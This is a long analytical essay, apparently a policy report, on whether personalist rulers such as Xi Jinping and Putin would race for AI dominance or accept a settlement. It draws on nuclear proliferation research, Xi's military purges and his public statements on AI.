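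A high share of years spent pursuing a bomb could also mean that personalist regimes are bad at building one. Libya tried from 1970 to 2003 and never succeeded, which adds 33 years to the total. Way and Weeks therefore ran a separate analysis of when countries start a program. In the simplest model, a personalist regime without a program was about two and a half times as likely as another regime to start one in a given year. This estimate is a better measure of rulers' intentions, but it rests on only 15 or 17 starts, and in some versions it is not statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level. If historians revised their views of two or three programs, the estimate could change a lot.

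Personalism seems to have made a nuclear program more likely, but even by the larger figures, most personalist rulers had none in most years. Many were too poor, and some had a powerful ally or no serious enemy.

### Why they wanted the bomb, and whether AI is similar

A central argument of Way and Weeks (2014) is that personalist rulers want nuclear weapons partly to protect themselves, as distinct from their countries. Such rulers often have reason to fear foreign intervention. A strong conventional army would help deter it but could also carry out a coup. A nuclear program puts military power in the hands of scientists, who are much less likely to overthrow them.

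Muammar Gaddafi gave up Libya's nuclear program in 2003, and in 2011 rebels with NATO air support overthrew and killed him. The Wilson Center's *Nuclear Weapons in International Politics* argues that authoritarian leaders may now have a more personal interest in keeping their nuclear ambitions, because people associate giving up a weapons program with the fall of the regime and the leader's death. It recommends that the United States weaken this association. A ruler considering limits on AI might reason from Gaddafi's example, particularly if the limits were hard to reverse.

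Personalist rulers also have fewer people around them who can object to the cost of nuclear weapons. North Korea paid for its nuclear program in the early 1990s while large numbers of its people starved. Way and Weeks cite an estimate that it later spent $700 million a year on nuclear weapons, close to 2 percent of its economy, about the share an average country spends on its entire military.

Foreign sanctions are less certain to restrain personalist rulers. A dictator can blame foreigners for hardship and take credit for defying them, so isolation may help him politically. But Way and Weeks cite research by Abel Escribà-Folch and Joseph Wright (2010) finding that sanctions were more likely to destabilize personalist rulers than party or military ones. Personalist rulers often depend on money from abroad to reward their supporters. Way and Weeks suggest that this comparison may be misleading,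 because constrained leaders might risk sanctions only when they have strong support at home.

A competing explanation is the ruler's past. Arms Control Wonk (2015), a blog on nuclear policy, describes a statistical analysis in which leaders who had taken part in a rebellion were five times as likely to pursue nuclear weapons as similar leaders who had not. Former rebels may care more about national independence and trust allies less. Some personalist rulers, though not Xi or Putin, were once rebels, so part of what looks like the effect of unchecked rule could be the effect of their rebel past.

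Like nuclear weapons, AI offers prestige and could strengthen a ruler without strengthening his generals, so a personalist ruler should want AI that he controls.

But the survival motive is weaker for Xi and Putin than it was for Gaddafi, because they already have nuclear weapons. No foreign army is likely to march on Beijing or Moscow, with or without better AI. The motive would grow stronger if a rival's AI could disable their nuclear forces or turn their elites against them, and a ruler might worry about this long before it was possible.

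A bigger difference is how much of the technology a ruler needs. A small arsenal can deter an invasion, so a dictator who wants only to survive does not need more bombs than the United States. Similarly, he might want sovereign AI, meaning models and computing that he controls and foreigners cannot switch off or shape, without caring much about who is ahead. Way and Weeks measured whether rulers wanted nuclear weapons at all. Their result is decent evidence that personalist rulers will refuse to go without a strategic technology, but weak evidence that they will take big risks to dominate it. The data are consistent with these rulers accepting a settlement that let them keep a capable AI of their own.

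The data also exclude countries once they acquire a nuclear weapon, so the Soviet Union drops out after its first test in 1949 and China after its first in 1964. The estimates therefore don't cover the later arms race between the superpowers, which looks more like a contest for dominance. There is some evidence from countries that have the technology to build a bomb but have not done so. Among these, personalist regimes appear more likely than others to start conflicts, which casts doubt on the expectation that a ruler will become more relaxed once he has the means to defend himself.

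### Why a feared ruler hears too little bad news

Even a ruler who weighs his options sensibly may misjudge his chances. Suppose the head of a state AI laboratory learns that its models are further behind than the plan assumed. If the last person who brought bad news lost his job, the laboratory head will probably report good progress. Officials at the ministry above him approved the budget, so they don't want to look closely. The ruler may then know less about the laboratory's progress than anyone else in the chain.

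The more people fear a ruler, the less he can learn from them, a problem political scientists sometimes call the dictator's dilemma. Secret police don't entirely solve it, because they also have careers to protect.

A little arithmetic shows how much it can matter. Say that a national AI program has a 30 percent chance of being good enough to win a race. If it is good enough, officials report that it is. If it isn't, they are frightened enough to report the same thing 80 percent of the time. When the ruler receives a favorable report, the true chance that the program is good enough is

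0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.8) ≈ 0.35.

A ruler who knows how frightened his officials are will learn almost nothing from the report. But a ruler who thinks they would hide bad news only 10 percent of the time will put the chance at 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1), or about 0.81. With a private prize of 1 and no elites to fear, a ruler races if the chance is above 0.50, so the second ruler would race after reading the same report.

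Fear among officials therefore makes a ruler overconfident only if he underestimates how afraid they are. That is an easy mistake to make, because the people who could correct him are the frightened officials. It probably gets easier with time, as blunt advisers leave and he is left with flatterers.

Rulers often make matters worse by keeping their subordinates from communicating with each other. Way and Weeks describe how Saddam Hussein, fearing a coup, restricted communication even between senior officers, which left Iraqi commanders almost unable to plan, coordinate units or carry out basic training. Such restrictions stop officers from plotting together, but also from discovering that the army is unready. Putin's apparent expectation of a quick victory in Ukraine in 2022 may have had a similar cause.

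Poor information may also help explain why some personalist regimes start nuclear programs and fail to finish them. In *Why some dictators get nuclear weapons*, Braut-Hegghammer looks at Iraq and Libya and links the varied results of such programs to leaders who dominate decisions at the expense of formal state institutions. But Stalin's Soviet Union, which Way and Weeks class as personalist despite its highly developed bureaucracy, built a bomb within a few years of the United States. China today is closer to Stalin's Soviet Union than to Libya.

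Officials may find it harder to lie to a ruler about AI than about an army, because anyone can compare public models and try foreign chatbots. They would find it easier to conceal problems with secret military systems, domestic chip production or the reliability of AI in actual use. They could also mislead a ruler about the other side. A security chief who wants a larger budget may exaggerate how close the Americans are to an unbeatable lead. One ruler who believed him might race out of fear, even with a poor chance of winning, while another might decide to settle while he still could.

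### Whether autocrats keep agreements

The evidence on whether autocrats make and keep agreements is more encouraging than their reputation suggests. Autocracies sign investment treaties, which let foreign companies take a government to arbitration, more readily than democracies do, and they seem to comply with them more often. Haggard and Cottiero (2021) cite Mattes and Rodríguez's *Autocracies and International Cooperation* (2014) as finding that authoritarian regimes act collectively, and describe later research on the regional organizations these regimes have created. Some of this cooperation reduces the prospects for democracy. Autocrats evidently can cooperate when it helps them stay in power, but we can infer little from this about agreements that would require them to give something up.

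Treaties against weapons of mass destruction are a better comparison, because they require a ruler to forgo a capability he might want. *Varieties of Authoritarianism* (Hallerberg and Kayser 2014) summarizes research by Alexandros Tokhi, who recorded whether autocracies in the Middle East complied with three such treaties. Tokhi argues that an autocracy is more likely to comply the longer it has had structures that constrain its leader. He also argues that compliance is more likely if businesses that profit from trade have some say, since they would suffer if the country became isolated.

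On the whole, this suggests that personalist rulers are less likely to comply, since a leader who has recently dismantled the constraints on him has removed most of what made compliance likely. The second part gives more reason to expect compliance from China than from Russia, because many Chinese companies depend on foreign customers. It is less clear that those companies influence government decisions. Tokhi's evidence also comes from one region, where no state is close to China or Russia in size and where outside powers could punish violations more easily than anyone could punish China.

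Trade may restrain even rulers who face no constraints at home. Mazumder (2017), in *Autocracies and the international sources of cooperation*, argues that autocracies start fewer militarized disputes as they become more central in the network of preferential trade agreements, which give member countries better access to one another's markets. But countries may also prefer to trade with peaceful autocracies, so peacefulness could partly explain the trade ties.

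A ruler's elites can make his promises more believable to foreigners only if they can act together against him, they would care if he broke a promise, and foreigners can see that both are true. Personalist rulers work hard to keep their elites from acting together. They replace independent officials with relatives and cronies, reorganize institutions before anyone can build a following in them, and make insiders complicit in abuses so that they will fall with the regime.

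### Applying the findings to Xi and Putin

The research's predictions about Xi depend on how he is classified. If China is still a machine, Weeks's results give no reason to think he is more likely than an elected leader to start a conflict. If he has become a boss, he belongs to the most belligerent type in Kim's analysis. Geddes's coauthors thought in 2018 that he was somewhere in between, but the four-type classification has no intermediate category. Putin is easier to classify, though "civilian" describes his regime only loosely because many of the people around him come from the security services.

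The rulers in these studies also differ from Xi and Putin in how they got their jobs. Weeks attributes part of the aggression of bosses and strongmen to the sort of person who seizes that much power, often by violence. Xi rose through a party that promoted him over several decades, Boris Yeltsin picked Putin as his successor, and both gathered personal power after taking office. The effect of missing restraints should apply to them, but the effect of selecting violent men may not. It would be a mistake to multiply their chances of racing by 2.5 or 5 based on averages that include Gaddafi and Saddam Hussein.

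Few rulers have been in a position like Xi's or Putin's. Way and Weeks count Stalin and Mao as personalist dictators, but not Nikita Khrushchev or Jiang Zemin. Stalin and Mao both led large countries that were behind the United States in nuclear weapons, the most important military technology of the time, and both spent heavily to catch up. That fits the theory, but a collective leadership might well have done the same. Britain and France also built nuclear weapons, and both were democracies.

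Khrushchev took the Soviet Union's most dangerous nuclear gamble even though his colleagues could remove him. In 1962 he secretly sent nuclear missiles to Cuba, partly to make up for an American lead in long-range weapons, and withdrew them after the United States found out. The other Soviet leaders forced him from office two years later. Their power to punish failure did not prevent the gamble, though it may have made another one less likely. There have been so few nuclear-armed autocracies that this one exception makes up a fair share of the relevant evidence.

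## How Xi Jinping gathered power and who can still constrain him

Khrushchev's colleagues could remove him in 1964 because the Soviet party's leading committees still worked and enough of their members were willing to act together. On paper, the Chinese Communist Party's Central Committee could also replace Xi, since it elects the general secretary, along with a Politburo of about two dozen people and the Politburo's seven-member Standing Committee. A party congress elects the Central Committee every five years, and the current one began its term in 2022 with 205 full members. But Xi might ignore a vote to replace him if the army supported him, so the Central Military Commission (CMC), which commands the armed forces, also matters. Xi has spent fourteen years making both bodies less likely to act against him.

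### What each step removed

When Xi became party leader in 2012, his predecessors still had allies in senior posts, and he targeted some of them in his first purge of the military. *The Purges Within China's Military Are Even Deeper Than You Think* (Lin, Hart and colleagues, 2026) reports that in his first five years Xi removed two former vice chairmen of the Central Military Commission, Guo Boxiong and Xu Caihou, and two serving members. Guo and Xu owed their posts to Jiang Zemin, the party leader until 2002. *Why Is Xi Still Purging His Generals?* (Wuthnow, 2026) cites an official list of 31 generals punished by March 2015. But most of them held obscure regional posts, perhaps because Xi wasn't yet strong enough to target more senior officers.

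Xi also brought down Zhou Yongkang, who had run domestic security with considerable independence. In 2013 he created a security commission that put the police and intelligence ministries under the party center and, in practice, under himself (Johnson 2026, *Late Stalinism in Beijing*).

Xi also reorganized the People's Liberation Army (PLA) in 2015 and 2016, replacing its powerful general departments with bodies tied more closely to the Central Military Commission (CMC). The party then codified the "chairman responsibility system" after its congress in October 2017. Under this system, Xi, as CMC chairman, has the final say on all major decisions about defense and building the armed forces. The other members can advise him but can't outvote him.

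For years Xi used this authority less than he could have. In *PLA Autonomy and the Chinese Military Purges*, Saunders describes an informal bargain in which the army stayed loyal to the party and the party let it run its own affairs. Each service got a proportional share of promotions, generals were promoted in order of age, and the army's own commissars and inspectors policed it. Xi had no time to manage two million soldiers himself, so he relied on generals he trusted.

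In October 2016 the Central Committee named Xi the "core" of the leadership, a title that Mao, Deng Xiaoping and Jiang had held but Xi's predecessor, Hu Jintao, had not. The title carries no legal powers, but it weakened the idea that the general secretary is only first among equals on the Standing Committee, and it made open disagreement with Xi look like disagreement with the party.

The end of presidential term limits in 2018 removed a legal limit only from the presidency, the weakest of Xi's three posts. The other two, party leader and CMC chairman, never had one. But the old rule had led everyone to expect him to go by a certain date, so an official who disliked his policies could keep quiet until 2022 and attach himself to a likely successor. After 2018, that official no longer had a departure date to wait for or a likely successor to support.

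Xi took a third term as party leader at the October 2022 party congress. He was 69, a year past the customary retirement age for senior leaders, and he filled the Standing Committee with loyalists. By then he had removed almost everyone at the top who owed their career to another leader. GZERO Media (2026) describes his grip on power after the congress as unrivaled since Mao.

### The purge of the high command

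The current military purge began in July 2023 with the Rocket Force, which controls China's nuclear missiles, and soon spread to the Central Military Commission (CMC). According to Asia Society's *IBB Elite Politics* (2026), it reached Defense Minister Li Shangfu in October 2023 and Miao Hua, who oversaw political work and promotions, in November 2024. He Weidong, one of the CMC's two vice chairmen, followed in 2025.

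Lin and colleagues, at the Washington think tank CSIS, built a database of generals and lieutenant generals to measure the purge since 2022. As of February 2026, they had found 36 who had been officially purged and another 65 who were missing or potentially purged. Of the 47 officers who were full generals in 2022 or were promoted to that rank later, 41 fell into one of those groups. Xi had promoted 35 generals and admirals to the top rank since 2020, and 29 of them were among those 41, so this was mostly a purge of his own appointees.

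The figure of 65 is less certain than the 36 because Lin and colleagues inferred it from officers' absences from meetings they should have attended. One missing theater commander later reappeared, but absence was often a sign of trouble. The Polish research center OSW found that 22 of the Central Committee's 33 generals missed its October 2025 meeting, and the army had already expelled eight of them. The committee then filled its vacancies from its list of alternates but, contrary to its usual practice, skipped every military officer on the list.

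### The fall of Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli

Zhang Youxia, the senior vice chairman of the CMC, looked safer than anyone. He had fought in the 1979 war with Vietnam, and his father had served with Xi's father in the revolution. At 75 he was well past normal retirement age. According to Mansoori's *What's Behind Xi Jinping's Purges?* (2026), he had also helped run earlier corruption investigations, which gave him damaging information about other officers.

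On January 24, 2026, the defense ministry announced that Zhang and Liu Zhenli, the chief of the Joint Staff Department, were under investigation. The next day the army's newspaper accused them of having "seriously trampled on and undermined" the chairman responsibility system, meaning that they had not deferred to Xi. They were also accused of betraying the party leadership's trust and damaging the army's ability to fight. The Wall Street Journal reported a suspicion that Zhang had leaked nuclear secrets to the United States, and there were rumors online of a failed coup. GZERO Media was skeptical of both stories.

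The later charges sounded more like an ordinary corruption case. When the Politburo expelled the two men from the party on September 21, Xinhua's *Zhang Youxia, Liu Zhenli expelled from CPC, military* (2026) listed cliques, disloyalty and huge bribes in return for promotions. Their cases then went to military prosecutors, and the penalties are likely to be severe. In May, Confirmado's *La Justicia de China condena a muerte a dos exministros de Defensa* (2026) reported death sentences for Li Shangfu and another former defense minister, Wei Fenghe, for bribery. In corruption cases, Chinese courts usually suspend death sentences for two years and later commute them to life in prison.

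The CMC had seven members in 2022. Zhang Youxia's fall left two, Xi and Zhang Shengmin, who is no relation to Zhang Youxia and made his career as the army's chief discipline inspector. Xi has begun to rebuild the ranks below the CMC. AP's *China's military promotes 2 new generals after anti-corruption purge thins ranks* (2026) reported that he promoted two officers to full general on July 3. By August new generals had taken over key commands, but CNA's *What China's new PLA leaders reveal about Xi's unfinished military rebuild* (2026) found that acting or unconfirmed officers seemed to hold many other senior posts.

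The Central Committee met again from October 26 to 29, with only 162 full members attending. Its communiqué, Xinhua's *中国共产党第二十届中央委员会第五次全体会议公报* (2026), confirmed 33 expulsions from the party, 16 of them in military cases. One of the 16 was Zhong Shaojun, a longtime aide whom Xi had placed inside the CMC's general office to watch the generals. The committee promoted Zhang Shengmin to the Politburo but announced no new CMC members.

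### What the purge was for

Wuthnow, of the US National Defense University, thinks Xi purged officers mostly because he wanted an army that could fight. He tested this against three rival explanations, using the careers of 43 officers the Pentagon listed as purged between 2023 and December 2025.

Xi probably wanted to do more than clean up missile procurement, because the purge spread beyond the Rocket Force and the equipment department. Those two places accounted for 13 of the 15 officers who fell before June 2024. That month Xi told a gathering of senior officers to widen the campaign, and 21 of the next 25 came from elsewhere.

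Factional struggle explains some of the cases. Eighteen of the 43 had served with He Weidong or in the same region as him at the same time. Some analysts believed that he and Miao Hua led a "Fujian clique" with roots in the 31st Group Army, but only four of the 43 had served in that unit, and He Weidong's former political commissar survived.

Wuthnow accepts that Xi may have been protecting his own power when he removed Zhang Youxia, one of only two experienced commanders left on the CMC after He Weidong's fall. But few of the 43 had career ties to Zhang. Of the 25 officers who fell after June 2024, 16 were operational commanders, responsible for having forces ready by 2027, the army's centenary and a deadline Xi has set for modernization. In 2025 inspectors had orders to look for training that was little like real combat.

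This evidence counts more against the faction theory than against the theory that Xi was protecting his power. Operational commanders are the officers who must prepare for war, but also the ones who could move troops against a ruler. Evidence of corruption doesn't establish Xi's motive either. Saunders suspects that most, and maybe all, of the officers eligible for top jobs were complicit. If nine in ten were corrupt, then about nine in ten of those removed purely for disloyalty would also be corrupt.

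Saunders, Wuthnow's colleague, is less concerned with the motive. He thinks Xi concluded that trusting senior generals and letting the army monitor itself had failed, whether the generals were dishonest, disloyal, disobedient or incompetent. The purge may therefore have ended the old bargain. Saunders sees four ways Xi could now control the army: promote younger generals with fewer connections, strengthen the army's internal monitors, keep rotating and purging commanders, or bring in outsiders such as the Ministry of State Security. He expects a mix of the first two.

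Johnson sees corruption as the official justification for the purge, not its cause, since nearly every senior official is corrupt in some sense. In his account, Zhang was dangerous because he represented a chain of command older than Xi's reforms. Removing him gave Xi more control but also removed one of the last institutions that could have steadied the regime during a crisis or a succession. Johnson expects such a system to last until its leader fails and then break down severely.

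Nye goes furthest, arguing that Xi purges people to show that he can, and that the purges will intensify as he ages and worries more about betrayal. Nye also suggests that Xi let He Weidong and Miao Hua attack Zhang's network, abandoned them when Zhang produced evidence against them, and then turned on Zhang. This account is plausible, but outsiders cannot check it.

Unlike these four, a few observers have seen the turmoil as a sign of weakness. After the October 2025 meeting, PISM's *China after the Fourth Plenum of the Central Committee* interpreted it as a continuing dispute between the leadership and the party apparatus, possibly over economic or foreign policy. Xi removed Zhang three months later without visible resistance, which makes a serious challenge to Xi less likely.

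These accounts overlap a good deal. Xi could have started with faulty missiles and crooked contracts and ended by removing a general who had become too powerful, and this seems the likeliest sequence. Still, the accounts make different predictions about the next two years:

- If readiness is the main aim, Xi should fill the CMC with experienced commanders at the 2027 congress, and the purges should ease as units pass inspection.
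- If Saunders is right that the bargain is over, promotions should stop following age and service quotas, and civilian auditors or intelligence officers may gain access to the army's secrets.
- If Johnson is right, the CMC should remain a formality even after Xi fills its seats, with no member who has a following of his own.
- If Nye is right, the generals whom Xi has promoted since December 2025 should start to fall too.

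Seventeen of the 33 expulsions in October 2026 were civilian cases. Some of these men had run state defense companies, so a campaign for military readiness could have targeted them. It is harder to see why such a campaign would target Liu Jianchao, a diplomat. His case slightly favors the broader political accounts, though he may simply have been corrupt.

### Who decides on AI

The Politburo Standing Committee has the final say on major policy, and Xi leads it. Below that level, several party and state bodies share responsibility for AI:

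- The Central Science and Technology Commission, a party body created in 2023, sets research priorities. Ding Xuexiang, a vice premier who once ran Xi's office, has led it, and the Ministry of Science and Technology does its staff work.
- The Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, which Xi chairs, controls internet policy. Its office, the Cyberspace Administration of China, regulates public chatbots.
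- The State Council, which is the cabinet under Premier Li Qiang, runs industrial policy. Its planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, steers investment, and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology oversees the chip and computing industries.
- The CMC has authority over military AI, which its equipment and science departments help to develop.
- The foreign ministry handles most international talks.

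Xi or one of his appointees heads each of these bodies. The purges have also reached officials who worked on technology. Li Shangfu used to run the CMC's equipment department. Jin Zhuanglong, one of the civilians expelled in October, was the industry minister until 2025. Their successors have good reason to avoid telling Xi that a program is in trouble.

Scientists and company founders have some access to Xi. The AI researcher Gao Wen spoke to the Politburo at a study session on AI in 2018, and another, Zheng Nanning, spoke at a second session in 2025. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the AI company DeepSeek, attended a meeting between Xi and business leaders in February 2025. These people may influence what Xi believes about his chances in an AI race, but they could not punish him for losing it.

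Outsiders know very little about how these decisions are made. The Standing Committee publishes no minutes, and no public record shows any member arguing for an AI race or for a deal. The CMC now consists only of Xi and a discipline inspector, and outsiders don't know whether it still discusses AI as a group.

### How likely elites are to punish him

The purges have probably lowered the penalties Xi can expect from elites, both for losing a race (*D*) and for settling (*S*). To remove him, officials or generals would have to find willing allies, agree on a replacement and act before the inspectors learned of the plan.

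Either penalty could still be above zero. If losing power would leave Xi 50 points worse off on the scale used earlier, even a 2 percent chance of a coup would be a penalty of 1 point. The purges may have created some of this risk. Saunders warns that if Xi kept purging the top ranks, frightened generals might try to remove him first.

Whether the generals' removal leaves Xi freer to race or to settle depends on which decision would have angered them more. Mansoori suggests that Zhang's experience of war may have made him reluctant to attack Taiwan. If Zhang was generally cautious and would have blamed Xi for a reckless defeat, his removal lowered *D*, and Xi is freer to race. If the fallen generals would have seen limits on Chinese AI as a humiliation, their removal lowered *S*, and Xi is freer to settle. There is no good public evidence of what any of them thought about AI.

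Xi's retreat from his "zero-Covid" policy is a rough guide to how safely he can back down. He had tied the policy closely to himself, but he dropped it in December 2022 after widespread protests and faced no visible punishment from elites for the reversal or the wave of deaths that followed. That suggests a low *S*. But he was responding to pressure from his own citizens and a fast-spreading virus, and elites might be less forgiving of a concession to the United States.

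### Dependence on officials

Xi can dismiss almost anyone, but he can't make officials do their jobs well. In 2014 he summoned senior officers and told them to return to the army's austere traditions. The scale of the current purge shows that many of them paid little attention, even after seeing two former vice chairmen purged. Wuthnow concludes that Xi, at the height of his power, has not achieved "absolute leadership" over the army.

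Officials can frustrate Xi without threatening him, so this limit has little direct effect on either penalty. It mainly lowers his chance of winning a race. A cautious laboratory director will avoid risky projects, and a provincial governor may announce data centers that nobody needs. The limit would also make a settlement harder to carry out, because Xi might sincerely order a halt to some kind of AI training and find a year later that a ministry had continued it.

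### Economic performance

The five-year plan that the party drafted at its October 2025 meeting contains no explicit target for annual growth. Chen and Shi (2026), in *China's Fourth Plenum 2025*, interpret the omission as a sign of reduced confidence, since economists think China needs growth of 4 to 5 percent a year to meet its long-term goals. An analysis of the meeting by Brookings, a Washington think tank, found that China lacked the money for any stimulus that would do more than stabilize the economy, and that its aging population was putting more pressure on public finances.

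A weak economy probably raises *D*. If Xi spent heavily on a race and lost it during a slump, he would have fewer favors to hand out and more disappointed people around him. The effect on *S* depends on the terms of the deal. A deal that gave Chinese companies better access to foreign chips and markets would be easy to defend at home, but one that held back Chinese AI would be much harder, because the plan bases future growth on technological self-reliance.

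Slow growth alone seems unlikely to bring Xi down. It has not stopped him so far, and nobody outside the leadership knows how bad a slump would have to be before elites acted.

### The army's readiness

The purges have left gaps in the chain of command. Lin and colleagues looked at 52 key posts and found that in February 2026 only 11 had regular appointees. Acting officers held 23, another 12 appeared vacant, and there was no information about the remaining six.

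Routine operations continued, and the number of Chinese military activities in the region rose in 2025, but the PLA took longer to begin major exercises around Taiwan after something provoked Beijing. It needed three or four days in 2024, compared with 19 days in one case and 12 in another in 2025. Joint exercises with Russia fell from 14 to six. Lin and colleagues think the purge of the Joint Staff Department, which plans such exercises, may be part of the reason, though the number of joint exercises varies from year to year anyway.

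An unready army makes losing an AI race more dangerous for Xi, particularly if the race turns into a military crisis. A defeat in battle would embarrass him far more than a disappointing language model, so *D* would be larger. The army's weaknesses could also raise *S* if officers believed that a deal would deny them technology they needed to compensate.

### Succession

Xi is 73 and has no designated heir. After the October 2025 meeting, the Indian news site Firstpost reported that analysts call the transfer of power a "forbidden question". The next party congress will meet in the second half of 2027. ABC News' *China elevates a military general to Politburo, seeks to strengthen party discipline* (2026) reported that Xi is widely expected to win a fourth five-year term there. He would be 79 by the end of it.

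The 21st party congress is unlikely to cause Xi trouble. In November 2026 the party began choosing its 2,360 delegates, under rules the Politburo adopted at meetings he led. Xinhua's *CPC initiates election process for delegates to 21st national congress* (2026) said political standards must come first, and Xinhua's *What to know about election of delegates to 21st CPC National Congress* (2026) described the process as an occasion to study Xi's doctrine.

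The lack of an heir protects Xi for now. Elites who wanted to punish him, whether for losing or for conceding, would first have to agree on a replacement, and many would probably prefer Xi to one another's candidates. Naming an heir would give them someone to gather around, which would raise both *D* and *S*. Past leaders prepared their civilian successors by making them vice chairmen of the CMC, so a civilian appointment there in 2027 would be an important sign that Xi is preparing an heir.

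Age could also change what Xi wants. The benefits of a settlement might take decades to arrive, by which time he will have left office. If he cares about his place in history, he has to consider what his successor will say about him, and Nye predicts that whoever wins the struggle to replace him will repudiate his legacy. That might tempt him to seek a triumph too large to disown, or it might equally make him wary of leaving a disaster that his successor could blame on him.

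## What Xi says AI is for, and what China is building

Xi has said a good deal about what AI is for. He seems to want China to lead in AI and AI to stay under control, two goals that may conflict. He has never said in public whether he would give up a chance of leading the world in AI for a guaranteed share of its benefits.

### What he tells officials and scientists

In July 2017 China's cabinet, the State Council, published a national plan to make China the world's main center of AI innovation by 2030. *China's Quest for AI Leadership* (2018), a working paper from the Indian think tank Takshashila, quotes the cabinet's reasons, which were to "enhance national competitiveness and protect national security".

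Xi gave more of his own views at Politburo study sessions, where an expert lectures and Xi then speaks. State media publish a summary afterward, partly to show lower officials what the leadership wants. Xi knows that foreigners read these summaries too, but Chinese officials have to act on them.

The Politburo has held two such sessions on AI. At the first, on October 31, 2018, Xi compared AI to the lead goose in a flock because it pulls other technologies and industries along. In *Translation* (2018), from Stanford University's DigiChina project, he calls AI "an important strategic handhold" for gaining the initiative in global technological competition. He wanted China to lead in core technologies and control them itself. He also wanted AI used in hospitals, schools, elder care and policing, and asked more briefly for it to be secure and controllable.

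The second session, on April 25, 2025, took place a few months after the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised the world with its models. According to ChinaTalk (2025), a newsletter on Chinese technology, DeepSeek was the obvious reason for the session. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, translated the official summary as *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025). Xi said at the session that China needed breakthroughs in theory, methods and tools to "win superiority in the field of AI". The Chinese word translated as "superiority", *youshi*, can also mean "advantage", so he may have meant something short of dominance. He told officials to face China's weaknesses, concentrate on advanced chips and basic software, and build a system of AI hardware and software that China controls.

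Xi has spoken about AI more often in 2026. On January 20 he told ministers at the Central Party School that AI was an "epoch-making technological transformation", according to OODA Loop's *Xi Jinping calls AI 'epoch-making' as China's focus tightens on domestic tech* (2026). On July 8 he told China's leading scientists that the country was changing from a participant in world science into a pioneer and leader. He also complained about wasted research money and told inspectors to punish corruption in grants and equipment purchases. Tracking People's Daily's *Xi's 6-Point Agenda for China's Science & Technology Advancement* has most of the July speech in Chinese and English.

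The last of Xi's six points on July 8 was about safety. He said the "double-edged sword" effect of AI and other new technologies was becoming increasingly apparent. In *Xi Jinping grows wary of AI risks* (2026), the research firm Trivium China thought his tone had moved from worrying that AI might go wrong to believing that it already was going wrong.

### The Shanghai keynote

Nine days later Xi opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai, which he had never attended before. His audience included foreign officials, many of them from developing countries. In the official English version of his speech, *Full text* (Xi, 2026), he asked how people should "get along with thinking machines" and made four recommendations, on openness, safety, cultural diversity and global governance.

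On safety, Xi called for laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response to ensure that AI is "always under human control". Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, writing about the speech in DigiChina's *Forum*, noted that the Chinese version uses the term *shikong*, "loss of control". She knows of no earlier time Xi used it about AI specifically. He also distinguished the "inherent" risks of AI from secondary ones, which may mean he worries about flaws in the models themselves as well as people misusing them.

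Arcesati doubts that Xi shares the concerns of Western researchers who fear superhuman AI. "Control" can mean several things in Chinese policy, including political control of what a chatbot tells its users and a preference for domestic over foreign technology. An essay in the party's main theory journal the day before the speech defined it broadly as people keeping their own judgment and power as machines spread. A leader could want all of that without having a view on whether an AI system might one day resist him.

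His best-known line was that AI development should not be "a solo performance by a single country". He did not name the United States, but he was clearly referring to it. This principle is easy for the country in second place to endorse. A promise that China would accept limits if it took the lead would have been more informative, but he did not make one.

Xi also asked countries to "jointly oppose overstretching the national security concept" in AI, which is how Beijing describes American limits on chip exports. Journalists disagreed about how friendly his message was. *Xi offers AI olive branch to the world* (Ng and Chan, 2026) emphasized cooperation, while Semafor's *Xi Jinping casts himself as leader of new AI world order* (2026) emphasized his challenge to American dominance. Both descriptions are reasonable, since Xi was inviting other countries to join a group based in Shanghai.

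### The World AI Cooperation Organization

Premier Li Qiang proposed the club, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), at the 2025 conference (Geopolitechs, 2025). The German broadcaster DW counted 29 countries that signed WAICO's founding agreement on July 16, 2026, including Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela. The rest are in Asia and Africa.

Kendra Schaefer, who leads technology research at Trivium China, told the DigiChina forum that WAICO is a deliberate counterweight to Western-led bodies and a way to get developing countries to use Chinese AI. She thinks the offer is more attractive than China's previous ones because many of these countries can't afford the best American models and don't want to live under rules others wrote. She wants to see a wider range of members before she is convinced.

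Xi's promises to these countries were modest. He promised developing countries 5,000 places in AI training courses and seminars over five years. That is seven or eight places per country per year for the more than 130 countries in the Group of 77, the main bloc of developing countries at the United Nations. He also promised AI application centers with six regional groups and an AI weather-warning system for 30 countries.

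WAICO gives other countries a share, but nothing Xi said about it would limit what China builds, so it does not count as settling in the sense used here. A ruler who planned to race would also have good reason to found it, since its members would be customers for Chinese models and might vote for Chinese technical standards.

### How the two messages differ

| Subject | To officials and scientists at home | To the Shanghai conference |
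|---|---|---|
| China's position | Win superiority and hold the high ground | No solo performance by any one country |
| Technology | Keep core technologies in China's own hands | Open source, collaboration and sharing |
| International rules | Increase China's influence over them | Reach consensus, with an important role for the UN |
| National security | AI policy must protect it | Countries should not overstretch it |
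| Risk | AI must be safe and controllable | AI must always stay under human control |

The two columns don't flatly contradict each other. In CSET's translation, Xi told the Politburo in 2025 that AI could be an international public good, and a country can give away finished models while guarding the chips and know-how behind them. But the columns would lead to very different policies if officials took them equally seriously. The left-hand column deserves more weight because most of the right-hand column consists of statements that are easy to make and bind no one.

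The last row is an exception because Xi has told both audiences that AI must remain controllable. He started telling the Politburo so in 2018, long before it could have impressed anyone abroad. That makes it more likely that he is sincere, though it is unclear exactly what he means by "controllable".

### Putting AI to work

Much of China's AI policy is about getting people to use the technology. The government's main program for this is AI Plus, which covers industry, science, consumer goods, public services and other areas. In August 2025 the State Council set the program a target of getting AI devices, agents and similar applications to more than 70 percent of their potential users by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030.

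China's 15th Five-Year Plan, published in March 2026 and running to 2030, continues in this direction. DigiChina's *Forum* (2026) points out that the plan is the first since today's kind of AI became popular and since the United States and its partners began limiting China's access to advanced chips.

Officials may have been too eager to please Xi. Luke James of Tom's Hardware described widespread worry in China about duplicated projects and idle data centers, and in July Xi told local governments not to chase trends blindly. This waste makes Chinese construction a poor guide to Xi's intentions, because idle data centers don't help China win an AI race.

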